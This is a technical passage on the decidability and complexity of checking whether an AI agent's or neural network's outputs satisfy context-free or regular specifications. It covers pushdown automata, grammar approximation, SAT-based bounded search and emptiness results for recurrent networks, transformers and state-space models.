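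These limits depend on the automaton's state when it reaches `X`, and no algorithm can determine in general which states are possible there. Uezato and Minamide avoid the problem by deleting the stack. This leaves a finite automaton, because the next state never depends on the stack's contents, and an algorithm can compute which of its states can occur before `X`. These may include states that the real automaton cannot reach, but they don't affect the result, because the real automaton fails to reach them only if it gets stuck on w₁, which already gives a counterexample.

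Nguyen and Ogawa instead construct one pushdown automaton that searches for counterexamples. It stores both machines' stacks on a single stack, alternating short segments of each. If the containment holds, no segment of the specification's stack needs to exceed a length that a formula gives in advance. The search takes doubly exponential time, and the length given by the formula is far too large to use directly. For two machines with one state and one stack symbol each, it is a number with 247 digits.

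A developer can test whether a particular automaton is superdeterministic, but no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a superdeterministic language.

The conditions can hardly be relaxed. Friedman and Greibach showed in 1979 that containment becomes undecidable if the automaton may accept with symbols left on its stack. Uezato and Minamide show that it also becomes undecidable if the condition on reading a symbol fixes only the next state, or only the change in height. As of 2016, they knew of no larger class for which the check works against every context-free grammar.

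Even balance with a single kind of bracket is undecidable when the model is an indexed grammar, which extends a context-free grammar by giving each variable its own stack. The proof uses strings with *i* openings, *j* closings, *j* openings and *i* closings, in that order, which are balanced exactly if *i* ≥ *j*. No algorithm can decide, for every indexed grammar that generates such strings, whether *i* ≥ *j* in all of them.

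### Visibly pushdown specifications

Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan introduced visibly pushdown languages in 2004. The alphabet is split in advance into calls, returns and internal symbols. The automaton pushes one stack symbol at every call, pops one at every return, and does not change the stack at internal symbols. For the file agent, `open` is a call, `close` is a return and the other three symbols are internal.

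*Adding Nesting Structure to Words* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2006) gives an example from program checking. Within each procedure, every write to a variable must be followed by a read before the procedure ends. Reads and writes inside the procedures it calls don't count. An automaton with a stack can check this rule using three states: nothing pending, read pending and failed. When it enters a procedure, it stores its current state on the stack and starts again with nothing pending. When it leaves, it restores the stored state if nothing is pending and fails otherwise. A finite automaton without a stack cannot check this rule, because procedures can call each other to any depth.

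Two visibly pushdown automata that split the alphabet into push, pop and internal symbols in the same way always push and pop together. One automaton can therefore simulate both by storing pairs of symbols on its stack, as *Beyond Language Equivalence on Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) explains. The class is closed under intersection and complement, so intersecting with the specification's complement still works as a check when nesting is unlimited. Complementing a nondeterministic automaton first requires making it deterministic, which can turn *n* states into as many as 2^(n²).

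This method also requires the model's possible outputs to form a visibly pushdown language. The file agent's grammar G generates such a language. Adding the rule `S → ask S delete` would change that, because the agent could then produce any number of `ask`s followed by equally many `delete`s. Matching them requires a stack, and a visibly pushdown automaton cannot use its stack on internal symbols such as `ask` and `delete`.

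How hard the check is, and whether it exists at all, depends on the model side:

| Model side | Containment in a visibly pushdown specification |
|---|---|
| Visibly pushdown, same split, both automata deterministic | Polynomial time |
| Visibly pushdown, same split, automata nondeterministic | EXPTIME-complete |
| Context-free, with a limit on unmatched calls and returns | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Any context-free language | Undecidable |

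The survey *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* gives the two results for visibly pushdown models, and *Visibly Pushdown Transducers with Well-nested Outputs* (Reynier and Talbot, 2016) gives the other two. Reynier and Talbot state theirs for transducers, machines that turn one string into another, but any context-free grammar can be converted into such a machine in polynomial time.

The undecidable case arises because a visibly pushdown specification may allow unbalanced strings. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether every output is balanced, but no algorithm can check whether every output is *un*balanced. Given an instance of Post's correspondence problem, suppose the model writes the upper row in opening brackets, with one kind for 0 and another for 1, and then the lower row backwards in closing brackets. The output is balanced exactly when the rows are equal. The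 model therefore satisfies the visibly pushdown specification "not balanced" exactly when the instance has no solution.

If the specification contains only strings in which every call has a return and every return has a call, any context-free model can again be checked against it. Uezato and Minamide point out that visibly pushdown automata that accept with an empty stack are a special case of superdeterministic pushdown automata. A model can still be checked against a specification that also allows unbalanced strings if the model's outputs have a limited number of unmatched symbols, counting any return as a match for any call. The file agent with the rule `S → ask S delete` meets this condition because it closes every file it opens. A developer can first test in polynomial time whether all outputs are perfectly matched, by treating every call as the same opening bracket and every return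 as the same closing bracket.

Older web pages raise the same issue because HTML lets authors omit many closing tags. Minamide and Tozawa thought it should be possible to check a grammar against HTML, since its rules determine where the missing tags belong, but they did not give an algorithm.

### Deterministic automata in general

Many practical formats are easy to parse because they have a deterministic pushdown automaton. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that an algorithm can decide whether two such automata accept the same language, a question open since the 1960s. However, determinism alone does not make it decidable whether one automaton's language is contained in the other's.

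Containment between deterministic context-free languages is undecidable. The grammars that encode Post's correspondence problem prove this, because a deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise the language on each side of the containment. An algorithm for containment would also decide equivalence, but an algorithm for equivalence, such as Sénizergues', does not necessarily decide containment. L ⊆ S holds exactly if L ∩ S = L, but Sénizergues' algorithm cannot be relied on to test that equality because L ∩ S may not be context-free.

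Containment remains undecidable even for simple machines, which have one state, read a symbol at every move and accept with an empty stack. Efficient algorithms exist for a narrower class called very simple deterministic pushdown automata. *Synchronizing Deterministic Push-Down Automata Can Be Really Hard* (2020) notes that containment is undecidable for the NTS languages, a larger class that includes the very simple ones. So even if a parser handles a format easily, there may be no algorithm that can check a model's grammar against it.

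### JSON and its schemas

Agents commonly write their tool calls in JSON, a text format that puts braces around objects with named fields and square brackets around lists. Quoted text can also contain braces and brackets, so a checker must first replace each quoted string with a single symbol. A finite-state machine can do this, and applying it to a context-free language gives another context-free language. After that step, every valid JSON document is balanced, and a hedge grammar can express the rules for commas, colons and values. An algorithm can therefore check any context-free output language against the syntax of JSON.

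JSON Schema is a language for stating which fields and values a document may have. Rules about the elements of a list work like the rules in a DTD. Rules about fields are harder to check because fields can come in any order. An automaton that requires 20 named fields has to record which ones have appeared, so it is better to split the requirement into one specification per field, as with the rule about 30 named files.

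Hedge grammars cannot express the keyword `uniqueItems`, which requires all elements of a list to be different, for the same reason that rules about file names of any length are not regular. They also cannot express a ban on repeated field names if the names can be arbitrary text.

If a filter makes the model's output conform to schema A, but the tool that receives it requires schema B, the developer needs to know that every document valid under A is also valid under B. This property is called containment. JSON Schema can express both "and" and "not", so containment holds exactly when no document satisfies "A and not B". Checking this is another emptiness test, and it is decidable for the classical part of JSON Schema. The result is about documents as data, so it applies to the model's text only if the filter enforces all of A and no length limit cuts the output off.

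## Reformulating a check that cannot be run

When a context-free specification belongs to none of these nested families, a developer may have no algorithm to run and must reformulate the check. Restricting what the system can emit is worth trying first, because the answer is still exact for the restricted system.

### Making the model side regular

A developer who filters a model's outputs can base the filter on a regular expression instead of a grammar. For a grammar that already exists, Nederhof's *Practical Experiments with Regular Approximation of Context-free Languages* uses a simple test of whether the grammar is self-embedding, meaning that some variable can derive a string that contains the same variable with symbols on both sides of it. A grammar that is not self-embedding always generates a regular language, and the paper gives an algorithm that builds the finite automaton.

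The file agent's grammar G is self-embedding because of the rule `S → open S close`. A flat version of the agent, which opens only one file at a time, passes the test:

`S → ε | read S | ask delete S | open B close S` and `B → ε | read B | ask delete B`

Each variable recurs only at the right-hand end of a rule, so the agent can no longer open a second file while the first is open. The test can also reject a grammar unnecessarily. For example, `A → ε | read A | A read` is self-embedding, although it generates the regular language `read*`.

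Even when the model's set of possible outputs is regular, the specification must also take a suitable form for the check to be decidable. The set of all strings, Σ*, is regular, and it is undecidable whether a general grammar generates all of Σ*.

### Writing down what is forbidden

One such form is a grammar that generates the forbidden strings. This grammar does not need to be complemented, so the product construction and the marking procedure can check a regular model against it in polynomial time. The grammar now comes from the specification and the automaton from the model.

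Some rules can be expressed by a context-free grammar of the forbidden strings but not by one of the allowed strings. Suppose an agent may delete only the file it has just asked about, and file names can have any length. The set of allowed strings is not context-free, but a pushdown automaton can find a mismatch. It guesses a position where the names differ and uses its stack as a counter to find the same position in the second name. The automaton that looks for an illegal step in a machine's run works in a similar way. A name that ends too early also counts as a mismatch.

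Describing the agent with a finite automaton limits which agents can pass this check. After the agent emits `ask`, a name and `delete`, the automaton's state must determine which name comes next, so an automaton with *n* states can comply for at most *n* names. The check therefore suits an agent with a fixed list of files. An agent that accepts arbitrary names will fail when described this way, even if it always repeats the name correctly.

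If the model's outputs form a context-free language, describing the forbidden strings with a context-free grammar does not make the problem decidable. Each puzzle in Post's correspondence problem can be written in this form, with one grammar for the model and another for the forbidden strings. An algorithm that decided whether two context-free languages share any string would therefore solve every such puzzle, and no algorithm can do that.

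### Deterministic and unambiguous specifications

A deterministic pushdown automaton can describe the allowed strings directly, because an algorithm can efficiently construct its complement, which describes the forbidden strings. *On the Complexity of the Universality and Inclusion Problems for Unambiguous Context-Free Grammars* (Clemente, 2020) explains that checking a regular model against this complement takes polynomial time. The specification "never more `delete`s than `ask`s" is deterministic, and so are many formats with a conventional parser.

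Unambiguous grammars are more general. A grammar is unambiguous if every string it generates has exactly one parse tree (a record of which rule produced each part of the string). The complement of the language generated by such a grammar may not be context-free, so the usual method fails. A different method works because the strings can be counted.

The grammar given earlier for the nesting rule is ambiguous, since `N N` can divide `read read read` in more than one way. An unambiguous grammar for the same language is

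`N → ε | open N close N | read N | ask N | delete N`

The first symbol of a string determines which rule applies, and an `open` has only one matching `close`. Counting parse trees therefore counts strings. If f(n) is the number of strings of length n, the rules give

f(n) = 3f(n − 1) + Σ f(i) f(n − 2 − i), where i runs from 0 to n − 2.

The counts for lengths 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 3 and 10. With five symbols, Σ* has 1, 5 and 25 strings of these lengths, so the grammar is not universal.

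To confirm universality, an algorithm has to compare the counts for every length at once. It treats them as the coefficients of a power series, f(0) + f(1)x + f(2)x² + …. The grammar's rules become polynomial equations that determine this series. The grammar is universal exactly when the series equals 1/(1 − 5x) for all sufficiently small x, and an algorithm can decide statements of this kind about real numbers.

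Containment of a regular language L follows from universality through the equation

L ⊆ S if and only if (S ∩ L) ∪ complement(L) = Σ*.

The complement is now on the model side, where it is easy to construct. If a deterministic automaton describes L, the grammar for the left-hand side of the equation is unambiguous too. Strings in L get their only parse tree from S ∩ L and strings outside L get theirs from complement(L), so no string has two. If the automaton for L is nondeterministic, Clemente first gives every transition its own symbol, which makes the automaton deterministic without multiplying its states. The specification must then accept the new symbols wherever it accepted the old ones.

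Containment holds if L and S ∩ L contain the same number of strings of each length. The flat file agent has 1, 1, 3 and 6 strings of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all of them obey the nesting rule. If the agent could also stop with a file open, it would have two strings of length 1, `read` and `open`, and only `read` would obey the rule.

Researchers have known since the 1970s that universality is decidable for unambiguous grammars. Clemente shows that the problem is in PSPACE, meaning that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide it. The same bound holds for checking whether a regular language is contained in an unambiguous context-free one. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (Balaji, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) improves the bound to a class inside PSPACE based on counting a machine's accepting runs. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity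 Class* (2024) still lists the exact complexity as open.

| Specification | Regular model side | Context-free model side |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of forbidden strings | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Unambiguous grammar | In PSPACE | Undecidable |
| Any context-free grammar | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Rewriting a specification to be unambiguous can make it much larger. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (2024) considers strings of *a*s and *b*s of length 2m that contain two *a*s exactly m places apart. For m = 2ⁿ + 1, the number of rules an ambiguous grammar needs is roughly proportional to n, whereas the size of the unambiguous grammar constructed in the paper is doubly exponential in n. There is also no algorithm that can test every grammar for ambiguity. A developer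 can instead use a parser generator that accepts only grammars with a deterministic parser, which are always unambiguous.

### Limiting the depth of nesting

If the agent has to nest, the developer can limit how deeply. A pushdown automaton whose stack cannot exceed a fixed height has finitely many combinations of state and stack contents, so it is a finite automaton. For the nesting rule with at most three files open, its states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and *failed*:

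- `open` raises the number by one, and leads from 3 to *failed*.
- `close` lowers it by one, and leads from 0 to *failed*.
- `read`, `ask` and `delete` change nothing, and *failed* has no way out.

Only state 0 accepts, because every file must be closed at the end. We call this specification N₃. A limit of *d* requires *d* + 2 states. With *k* kinds of bracket, the automaton must also record which kinds are open and in what order, since each sequence requires different closing symbols. This requires 1 + k + k² + … + k^d states, plus *failed*.

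| Depth limit | One kind of bracket | Two kinds | Ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 states | 16 | 1,112 |
| 5 | 7 states | 64 | 111,112 |
| 10 | 12 states | 2,048 | 11,111,111,112 |

Any context-free model can be checked against such an automaton, but in the product construction, a single grammar rule with two variables on the right can produce as many rules as the cube of the number of states. With 2,048 states, that is 8.6 billion rules.

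The limit also changes the specification, so the grammar G does not satisfy N₃. The developer can build the same limit into the filter, so the agent never opens a fourth file. Otherwise, the check can cover only outputs within the limit, and deeper outputs go unchecked.

Real outputs often have shallow nesting, as in most of the PHP programs that Minamide and Tozawa tested. But an automaton that tracks every combination of tags to that depth would be enormous, so their method for unlimited nesting works better for tags. A depth limit is more useful when there are few kinds of bracket and the specification has no decision procedure of its own.

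### Approximating with a regular language

If restricting the agent is unacceptable, the developer can check an approximation instead. It is safe to either enlarge the model's language L to a superset L⁺ or shrink the specification S to a subset S⁻. If L⁺ ⊆ S or L ⊆ S⁻, then L ⊆ S. Both checks will fail if there is a real violation, because any output in L and outside S is also in L⁺ and outside S⁻.

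A failed check is less informative, because the counterexample may be a string that is in L⁺ but not in L, or one that is in S but not in S⁻. If L is under-approximated and S over-approximated instead, any reported violation is real, but a pass does not prove that L is contained in S.

Shrinking the specification to a regular language makes the problem decidable for any context-free grammar that describes the model, but enlarging the model to a regular language makes it decidable only for certain forms of specification.

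Nederhof describes a way to enlarge a grammar's language. Each variable gets a small automaton for its rules. Normally, a parser that has finished with a variable returns to the rule that called it, which requires a stack. The approximation lets it return to any rule that could have called the variable. For G, this keeps `ask` and `delete` together but loses the link between `open` and `close`, and the result is

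`(open | close | read | ask delete)*`

This language satisfies the ask rule, so G certainly does too. The same approximation violates the nesting rule, with `close` as the counterexample. That counterexample is a false alarm, because a membership test shows that G cannot generate the string `close` alone.

Which approximation works depends on the rule. One approximation is the set of all strings obtained by deleting symbols from a language's strings. This set is always regular, and an algorithm can compute it for any context-free grammar. But it would be useless for the ask rule, since deleting `ask` from `ask delete` creates a violation.

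Nederhof also gives a more precise version that records up to the last *d* − 1 calls, for a chosen number *d*. With *d* = 2, the automaton for G rejects `close` but still accepts `open close close`. Increasing *d* never removes every false alarm here, because G can generate any number of `open`s followed by equally many `close`s, and a finite automaton that accepts all these strings must also accept some with unequal numbers. No regular language contains L(G) and lies within N, so checking that L(G) lies within N requires the methods for nested specifications.

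### Refining the approximation automatically

Gange, Navas and colleagues, in *A Complete Refinement Procedure for Regular Separability of Context-Free Languages*, built a tool called Covenant that improves an approximation whenever it gives a false alarm. Covenant takes two context-free grammars and tries to determine whether their languages overlap. For verification, one grammar describes the model's outputs and the other the forbidden strings. The procedure is a loop:

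1. Enlarge both languages to regular ones.
2. If the regular languages do not overlap, stop: the containment holds.
3. Otherwise, pick a string *w* in the overlap. If *w* is in both original languages, stop: it is a real counterexample.
4. If not, remove *w* and strings like it from the approximation of each language that does not contain *w*, and return to step 2.

Removing only *w* would rarely finish, because infinitely many false alarms may remain. Covenant therefore generalises *w* to a pattern, adding repetition as long as the pattern contains no string of the original language. Gange and colleagues illustrate this with strings of *a*s followed by one more *b* than there are *a*s, approximated by `a*b*`. If the false alarm is `aab`, repeating the first `a` is safe and gives `a*ab`. Making the second `a` repeatable too would allow `b`, which belongs to the language, so the procedure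 rejects this. The final pattern is `(a*(ab)*)*`, and removing it also eliminates infinitely many other false alarms.

In a longer example, every string in both languages begins with a non-empty string followed by its reversal. The strings then end in one or more copies of `ba` in one language and one or more copies of `ab` in the other. The procedure starts from approximations that allow every string, and after five false alarms it finds that one language's strings all end in *a* and the other's all end in *b*.

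Two languages are regularly separable if some regular language contains all of one and none of the other. Gange and colleagues prove that the loop always finishes on such a pair if it removes every possible generalisation of *w* at once. They also prove that it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, as long as it does not keep passing over the same candidate string. A greedy version removes one generalisation at a time and takes less computation, but they leave open whether it always finishes on separable pairs. If the languages are disjoint but not separable, as with L(G) and the strings that break the nesting rule, the loop runs forever.

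The developer cannot in general find out beforehand whether a pair is separable. *On Separation by Locally Testable and Locally Threshold Testable Languages* (2013) gives a version of the original proof, which Thomas Szymanski and John Williams published in 1976. For any Turing machine, it constructs two grammars. Both generate sequences of 2k configurations followed by a row of marker symbols:

- In the first language, every step from an odd-numbered configuration to the next is legal, and there are *k* markers.
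- In the second, the sequence starts with the machine's starting configuration, every step from an even-numbered configuration is legal, and there are 2k markers.

The languages have no strings in common because their numbers of markers differ. If a string from each begins with the same configurations, those configurations follow the machine's actual run, since one grammar or the other checks each step. If the machine halts, these shared beginnings have a maximum length, and a finite automaton can separate the languages by reading slightly further than that. If it never halts, the first 2*k* configurations of its run occur in strings from both languages for every *k*, so a separating automaton would have to distinguish *k* markers from 2*k*. An automaton with *n* states cannot do this when *k* = *n*!, because by then it is repeating a cycle whose length divides *n*!, and another *n*! markers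 return it to the same state. The languages are therefore separable exactly when the machine halts.

Separability can be undecidable even where disjointness is easy to check. Bojańczyk (2017), in *It is undecidable if two regular tree languages can be separated…*, credits Eryk Kopczyński with proving this for visibly pushdown languages. More restricted separators can be easier to find. According to *A Characterization for Decidable Separability by Piecewise Testable Languages* (2014), an algorithm can decide whether two context-free languages have a separator that depends only on which symbols occur and in what order, up to a fixed number of symbols. The rule "no `delete` anywhere after an `open`" is of this kind.

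Gange and colleagues tested Covenant on 12 models of concurrent programs, including versions of a Bluetooth driver, and it solved each in under a second. An earlier tool took over an hour on two of them with either setting. But only one program needed refinement, and when Covenant started from approximations that allowed everything, it solved none in a reasonable time. Its success therefore depended mostly on the initial approximation, which came from Nederhof's work.

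They also constructed 11 harder pairs of grammars, leaving out pairs that are disjoint but not separable. The greedy version solved all 11 in at most 0.04 seconds. The version with the termination guarantee exceeded the one-minute limit on three pairs with the better starting approximation and on five without it. The greedy version is therefore the better one for a developer to run first, despite its weaker guarantee.

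### Searching for short counterexamples

The last option is to check only outputs up to some length *k*. Testing every string one by one soon becomes impractical, because with five symbols there are about 95 trillion strings of length 20. *Analyzing Context-Free Grammars Using an Incremental SAT Solver* (Axelsson, Heljanko and Lange, 2008) instead turns the search into a formula of propositional logic and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true.

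The formula has two kinds of Boolean variable. The first kind represents which symbol is at each position of the unknown string, and the second represents whether a given grammar variable generates the substring from position *i* to position *j*. For a rule `A → B C`, the formula relates `A` generating a substring to `B` generating its first piece and `C` generating the rest, at every possible split. It also requires that the model's start variable generates the whole string and that the specification's start variable does not. Any solution gives a counterexample. If there is no solution, the solver can reuse much of its work when the developer increases *k*.

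The formula's size grows with the cube of *k*. When *k* is 1,000 symbols, the formula is on the order of a billion times the size of the grammars, so this method suits short sequences of actions better than long texts.

If the search finds no counterexample, the containment holds for all outputs of up to *k* symbols. This proves containment for every output if the system cannot produce anything longer and the model's grammar includes the unfinished strings that a length limit creates. Limiting output length also makes some checks of a network's own weights possible.

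A search that finds no counterexample may provide very little evidence about longer outputs, even if the specification is unambiguous and its grammar is small. Clemente gives a family of grammars in which each new level doubles the range of lengths allowed. With `read` as the only symbol, one of these grammars has 41 variables and allows every string of fewer than 1,048,576 `read`s. An agent that can emit any number of `read`s violates this specification, but a search would have to reach strings of 1,048,576 `read`s to find a counterexample.

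## Checking the network itself

The checks described so far require the model to be given as a grammar or an automaton. Developers usually have a trained network instead, and it would be simpler to check its weights directly. Whether that is possible depends on how precisely the network computes. No algorithm can check networks with unlimited precision, even against regular specifications. If networks use a fixed number of bits per number, regular specifications can be checked with an enormous amount of computation, but context-free specifications still can't be checked in general.

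### Does the network accept any string?

Most of the theorems concern recognisers, networks that read a whole string and then accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. A recogniser computes a number from the string and accepts the string if that number passes a threshold. Its language is the set of strings it accepts. The file agent is a generator, because it produces a string one token at a time.

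The basic question about a recogniser is whether it accepts any string. This is the emptiness problem, which papers on networks often call satisfiability. It is a special case of checking regular specifications, because the empty language is regular and the recogniser's language L satisfies L ⊆ ∅ exactly when L is empty. So if no algorithm decides emptiness for a class of networks, no algorithm can check those networks against every regular specification.

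Checking a network against a realistic specification, like checking a grammar, means determining whether the network's language and the complement of the specification have a string in common. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, consider a network that should accept an input only if every key has a value directly after it. The network breaks this rule exactly if it accepts some string in which a key has no value directly after it.

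Emptiness matters for generators too. Given a recogniser, one can build a generator that gives `delete` the highest score as first token if the recogniser accepts the prompt, and `ask` the highest score otherwise. Under greedy decoding, this generator never begins an answer with `delete` if and only if the recogniser's language is empty. So where emptiness is undecidable, no algorithm can check even the first token of these generators' answers across all prompts.

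### Recurrent networks with unlimited precision

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. Bollig proves that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks whose hidden layer uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are finite automata whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the symbol read. A string's acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton ends in an accepting state after reading it.

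Bollig uses these probabilities to encode Post's correspondence problem. The main component is a two-state automaton that reads 0s and 1s. The probability *p* that it is in its accepting state starts at 0. Reading a 0 changes *p* to p/2, and reading a 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. The string 110 therefore changes *p* to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the string in reverse.

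For a given puzzle, one automaton computes this fraction for the upper row and another computes it for the lower row. Both read only the names of the chosen pairs. A combined automaton accepts with probability

½p₁ + ½(1 − p₂),

which equals ½ exactly when the two fractions agree. In the puzzle from Hopcroft and Ullman, the solution `b a a c` gives 101111110 in both rows, so both fractions are 253/512 and the combined probability is ½. (Different rows could give the same fraction if they differed only in zeros at the start, so Bollig first recodes the puzzle to make every string begin with 1.) An algorithm that could tell whether any string has an acceptance probability of ½ would therefore solve every puzzle.

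Recognisers usually accept above a threshold, not at one exact value. To cover that case, Bollig builds an automaton with acceptance probability *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the combined probability above. This product reaches its maximum, ¼, only when *r* is ½.

A recurrent network can simulate any probabilistic automaton by storing the probability of each automaton state in its hidden state. But the automaton has a separate table of probabilities for each symbol, while the network has only one table of weights. Bollig copies the states so that only one symbol leads into each copy, then adds the tables together. At each step, the network subtracts 1 from every copy that does not match the current symbol, and ReLU sets the result to zero.

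The proof needs unlimited precision because every 0 or 1 adds a binary digit to the fractions. If each of *D* numbers in the hidden state has only *k* bits, the hidden state has at most 2^(kD) possible values. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that the network is then a finite automaton with at most that many states. The product construction applies in principle, but with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the automaton can have 2^16,000 states, a number with 4,817 digits.

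### Transformers with unlimited precision

A transformer processes all positions of a string together, in layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a score for every position visible from the current one, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes the result. Softmax attention, the kind used in practical models, gives every visible position some weight. Hard attention gives weight only to positions with the highest score, which makes it easier to analyse.

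Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness is undecidable for transformers with hard attention. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may stand next to or below each other, and a required first and last tile. The player chooses a number of rows and fills a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists, because the rows can record successive configurations of a Turing machine.

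A string lists the tiles row by row, and a transformer with four layers checks it:

1. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the string.
2. The third layer looks up the tile before, the tile after and the tile directly below, and checks the rules. For example, the middle tile of the third row is at position 5. That row has three tiles, so the tile below is at position 8.
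3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position, which accepts if there were no errors.

This transformer accepts exactly the solutions of the puzzle, so its language is empty if and only if the puzzle has no solution. It can check every step because attention can look up the same position any number of times, whereas a pushdown automaton cannot check every step with its single stack. Emptiness is therefore undecidable for these transformers, although it is easy to decide for context-free grammars.

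The result still holds at logarithmic precision, where the number of bits may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough because every number in the construction is at most polynomial in the length. However, the proof relies on hard attention and on an unusual encoding that gives each position both its number and the sum of all position numbers up to it. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the result also holds for softmax attention.

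*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a much simpler design. It proves that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about positions. The output of such a network depends only on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order of the symbols. The proof uses these counts as the unknowns in a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem.

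The equation xy = 6 shows how the network calculates. Let *x* be the number of `a`s in a string and *y* the number of `b`s, and add one end marker to the string. A string with two `a`s and three `b`s then has six positions.

- If all scores are equal, attention takes a plain average, which gives the frequencies 2/6 for `a` and 3/6 for `b`.
- To multiply them, each `a` position keeps the value 3/6 and every other position changes it to 0. Averaging again gives (2 × 3/6)/6 = 6/36.
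- The end marker has frequency 1/6, so the network represents the constant 6 as 6 × 1/6 × 1/6, which is also 6/36.

The two sides agree, so the network accepts. Softmax causes no difficulty because it gives equal scores equal weights. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be split into quadratic ones by adding unknowns. For instance, x³ = y becomes z = x² and xz = y. The result no longer holds with only one layer of plain averaging, and *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) lists the case of one softmax layer as open.

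The proof uses networks built by hand to encode equations, and these may have little in common with trained ones. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues therefore trained softmax transformers to tell whether the number of `b`s in a string was at most the *k*th power of the number of `a`s, for *k* from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. Training can thus find good approximations to polynomial conditions, but the errors show that the trained networks did not compute the conditions exactly, which the proof requires. A particular trained network may still be easy to check, as many grammars are.

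State-space models, a more recent alternative to transformers, have the same limitation. Each layer keeps a running list of numbers, as a recurrent network does, but its update is linear:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where x_t is the layer's input at step *t*. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, encode a machine with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. The halting problem is undecidable for these machines too. The network reads a list of the machine's states and actions. One layer adds up the changes to the counters, a second recovers the previous state to check each step, and a third adds up the errors. The counters never exceed the length of the list, so logarithmic precision is again enough.

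### Networks that generate text

Checking a recurrent generator's output can be undecidable even for a single prompt. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use an older construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in which a recurrent network runs a Turing machine. One number in the hidden state can store a stack as a fraction in base 4, and two stacks can represent the machine's tape. Another number stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1.

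Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this number to the network's output probabilities. At every step, the network continues or stops with probability ½ each, until the machine halts and the probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to a one-state probabilistic automaton if and only if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether such a network and automaton are equivalent.

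The same construction shows that no algorithm can check the outputs of all such networks against the ask rule, even for one fixed prompt and with greedy decoding. Let the top-scoring token be `read` while the machine is running and `delete` once it halts. Under greedy decoding the network produces just one sequence, which breaks the ask rule exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could check every such network would solve the halting problem.

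Transformers gain similar power when they read their own output. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, explain that a transformer can carry out any computation if it keeps appending tokens to its input and reading the result, which is called chain of thought. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends this to softmax attention with causal masking, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in current language models. Both results require an unlimited context length.

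Putting a probability threshold on whole strings does not always avoid the problem. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given regular language contains a string to which a recurrent generator gives a weight of at least *c*. Their theorem covers generators whose weights do not add up to 1, which can happen if some runs never end.

If the weights add up to 1, a program can list strings until the remaining probability is less than *c*. No unlisted string can then have a probability of *c* or more. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this argument to show that a program can test whether such a generator and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than *c* on a string. But they cite a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every recurrent generator with ReLU, whether its weights add up to 1.

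### Limiting the length

If the input can have at most *n* symbols, an algorithm can try every string, so emptiness is decidable for any network that a computer can run. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem's complexity depends on how one writes *n*, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. The problem is NP-complete for every class of transformers that includes the kind used in the tiling proof if *n* is written in unary, where 1,024 takes 1,024 strokes. In binary, where 1,024 takes only 11 digits, it is NEXPTIME-complete.

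NP-complete means that a program can quickly confirm that a supplied string is accepted, but no known algorithm can always find such a string in polynomial time. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class for candidates that may be exponentially long, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The unary result is more informative for a model with a fixed context window, because reading a full window already takes at least *n* steps.

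Verification is hard even without the special position encoding used in the tiling proof. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* studies transformers with finite arithmetic, a length limit and two causally masked, single-head attention layers. Deciding whether such a network avoids a given output on every allowed input is co-NP-complete. A single bad input refutes the claim that it does, but no known method gives a short proof for every case where the claim is true.

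If the length limit is written in unary, a context-free specification is barely harder to check than a regular one. A program can verify a candidate violation by running the network on the string and then using a parser to test whether the grammar generates it. Both steps take polynomial time, so deciding whether a violation exists is still in NP.

### Fixing the precision

With fixed precision, emptiness can be decidable even when inputs have no length limit. The usual proof shows that if a network accepts any string, it accepts one of bounded length. Alsmann and Lange show that a state-space model with *L* layers, *d* numbers per layer and *b* bits per number accepts some string of at most 2^(2Ldb) symbols if it accepts any. On a longer string, the model's complete state must repeat, and removing the symbols between the repeats doesn't change the result.

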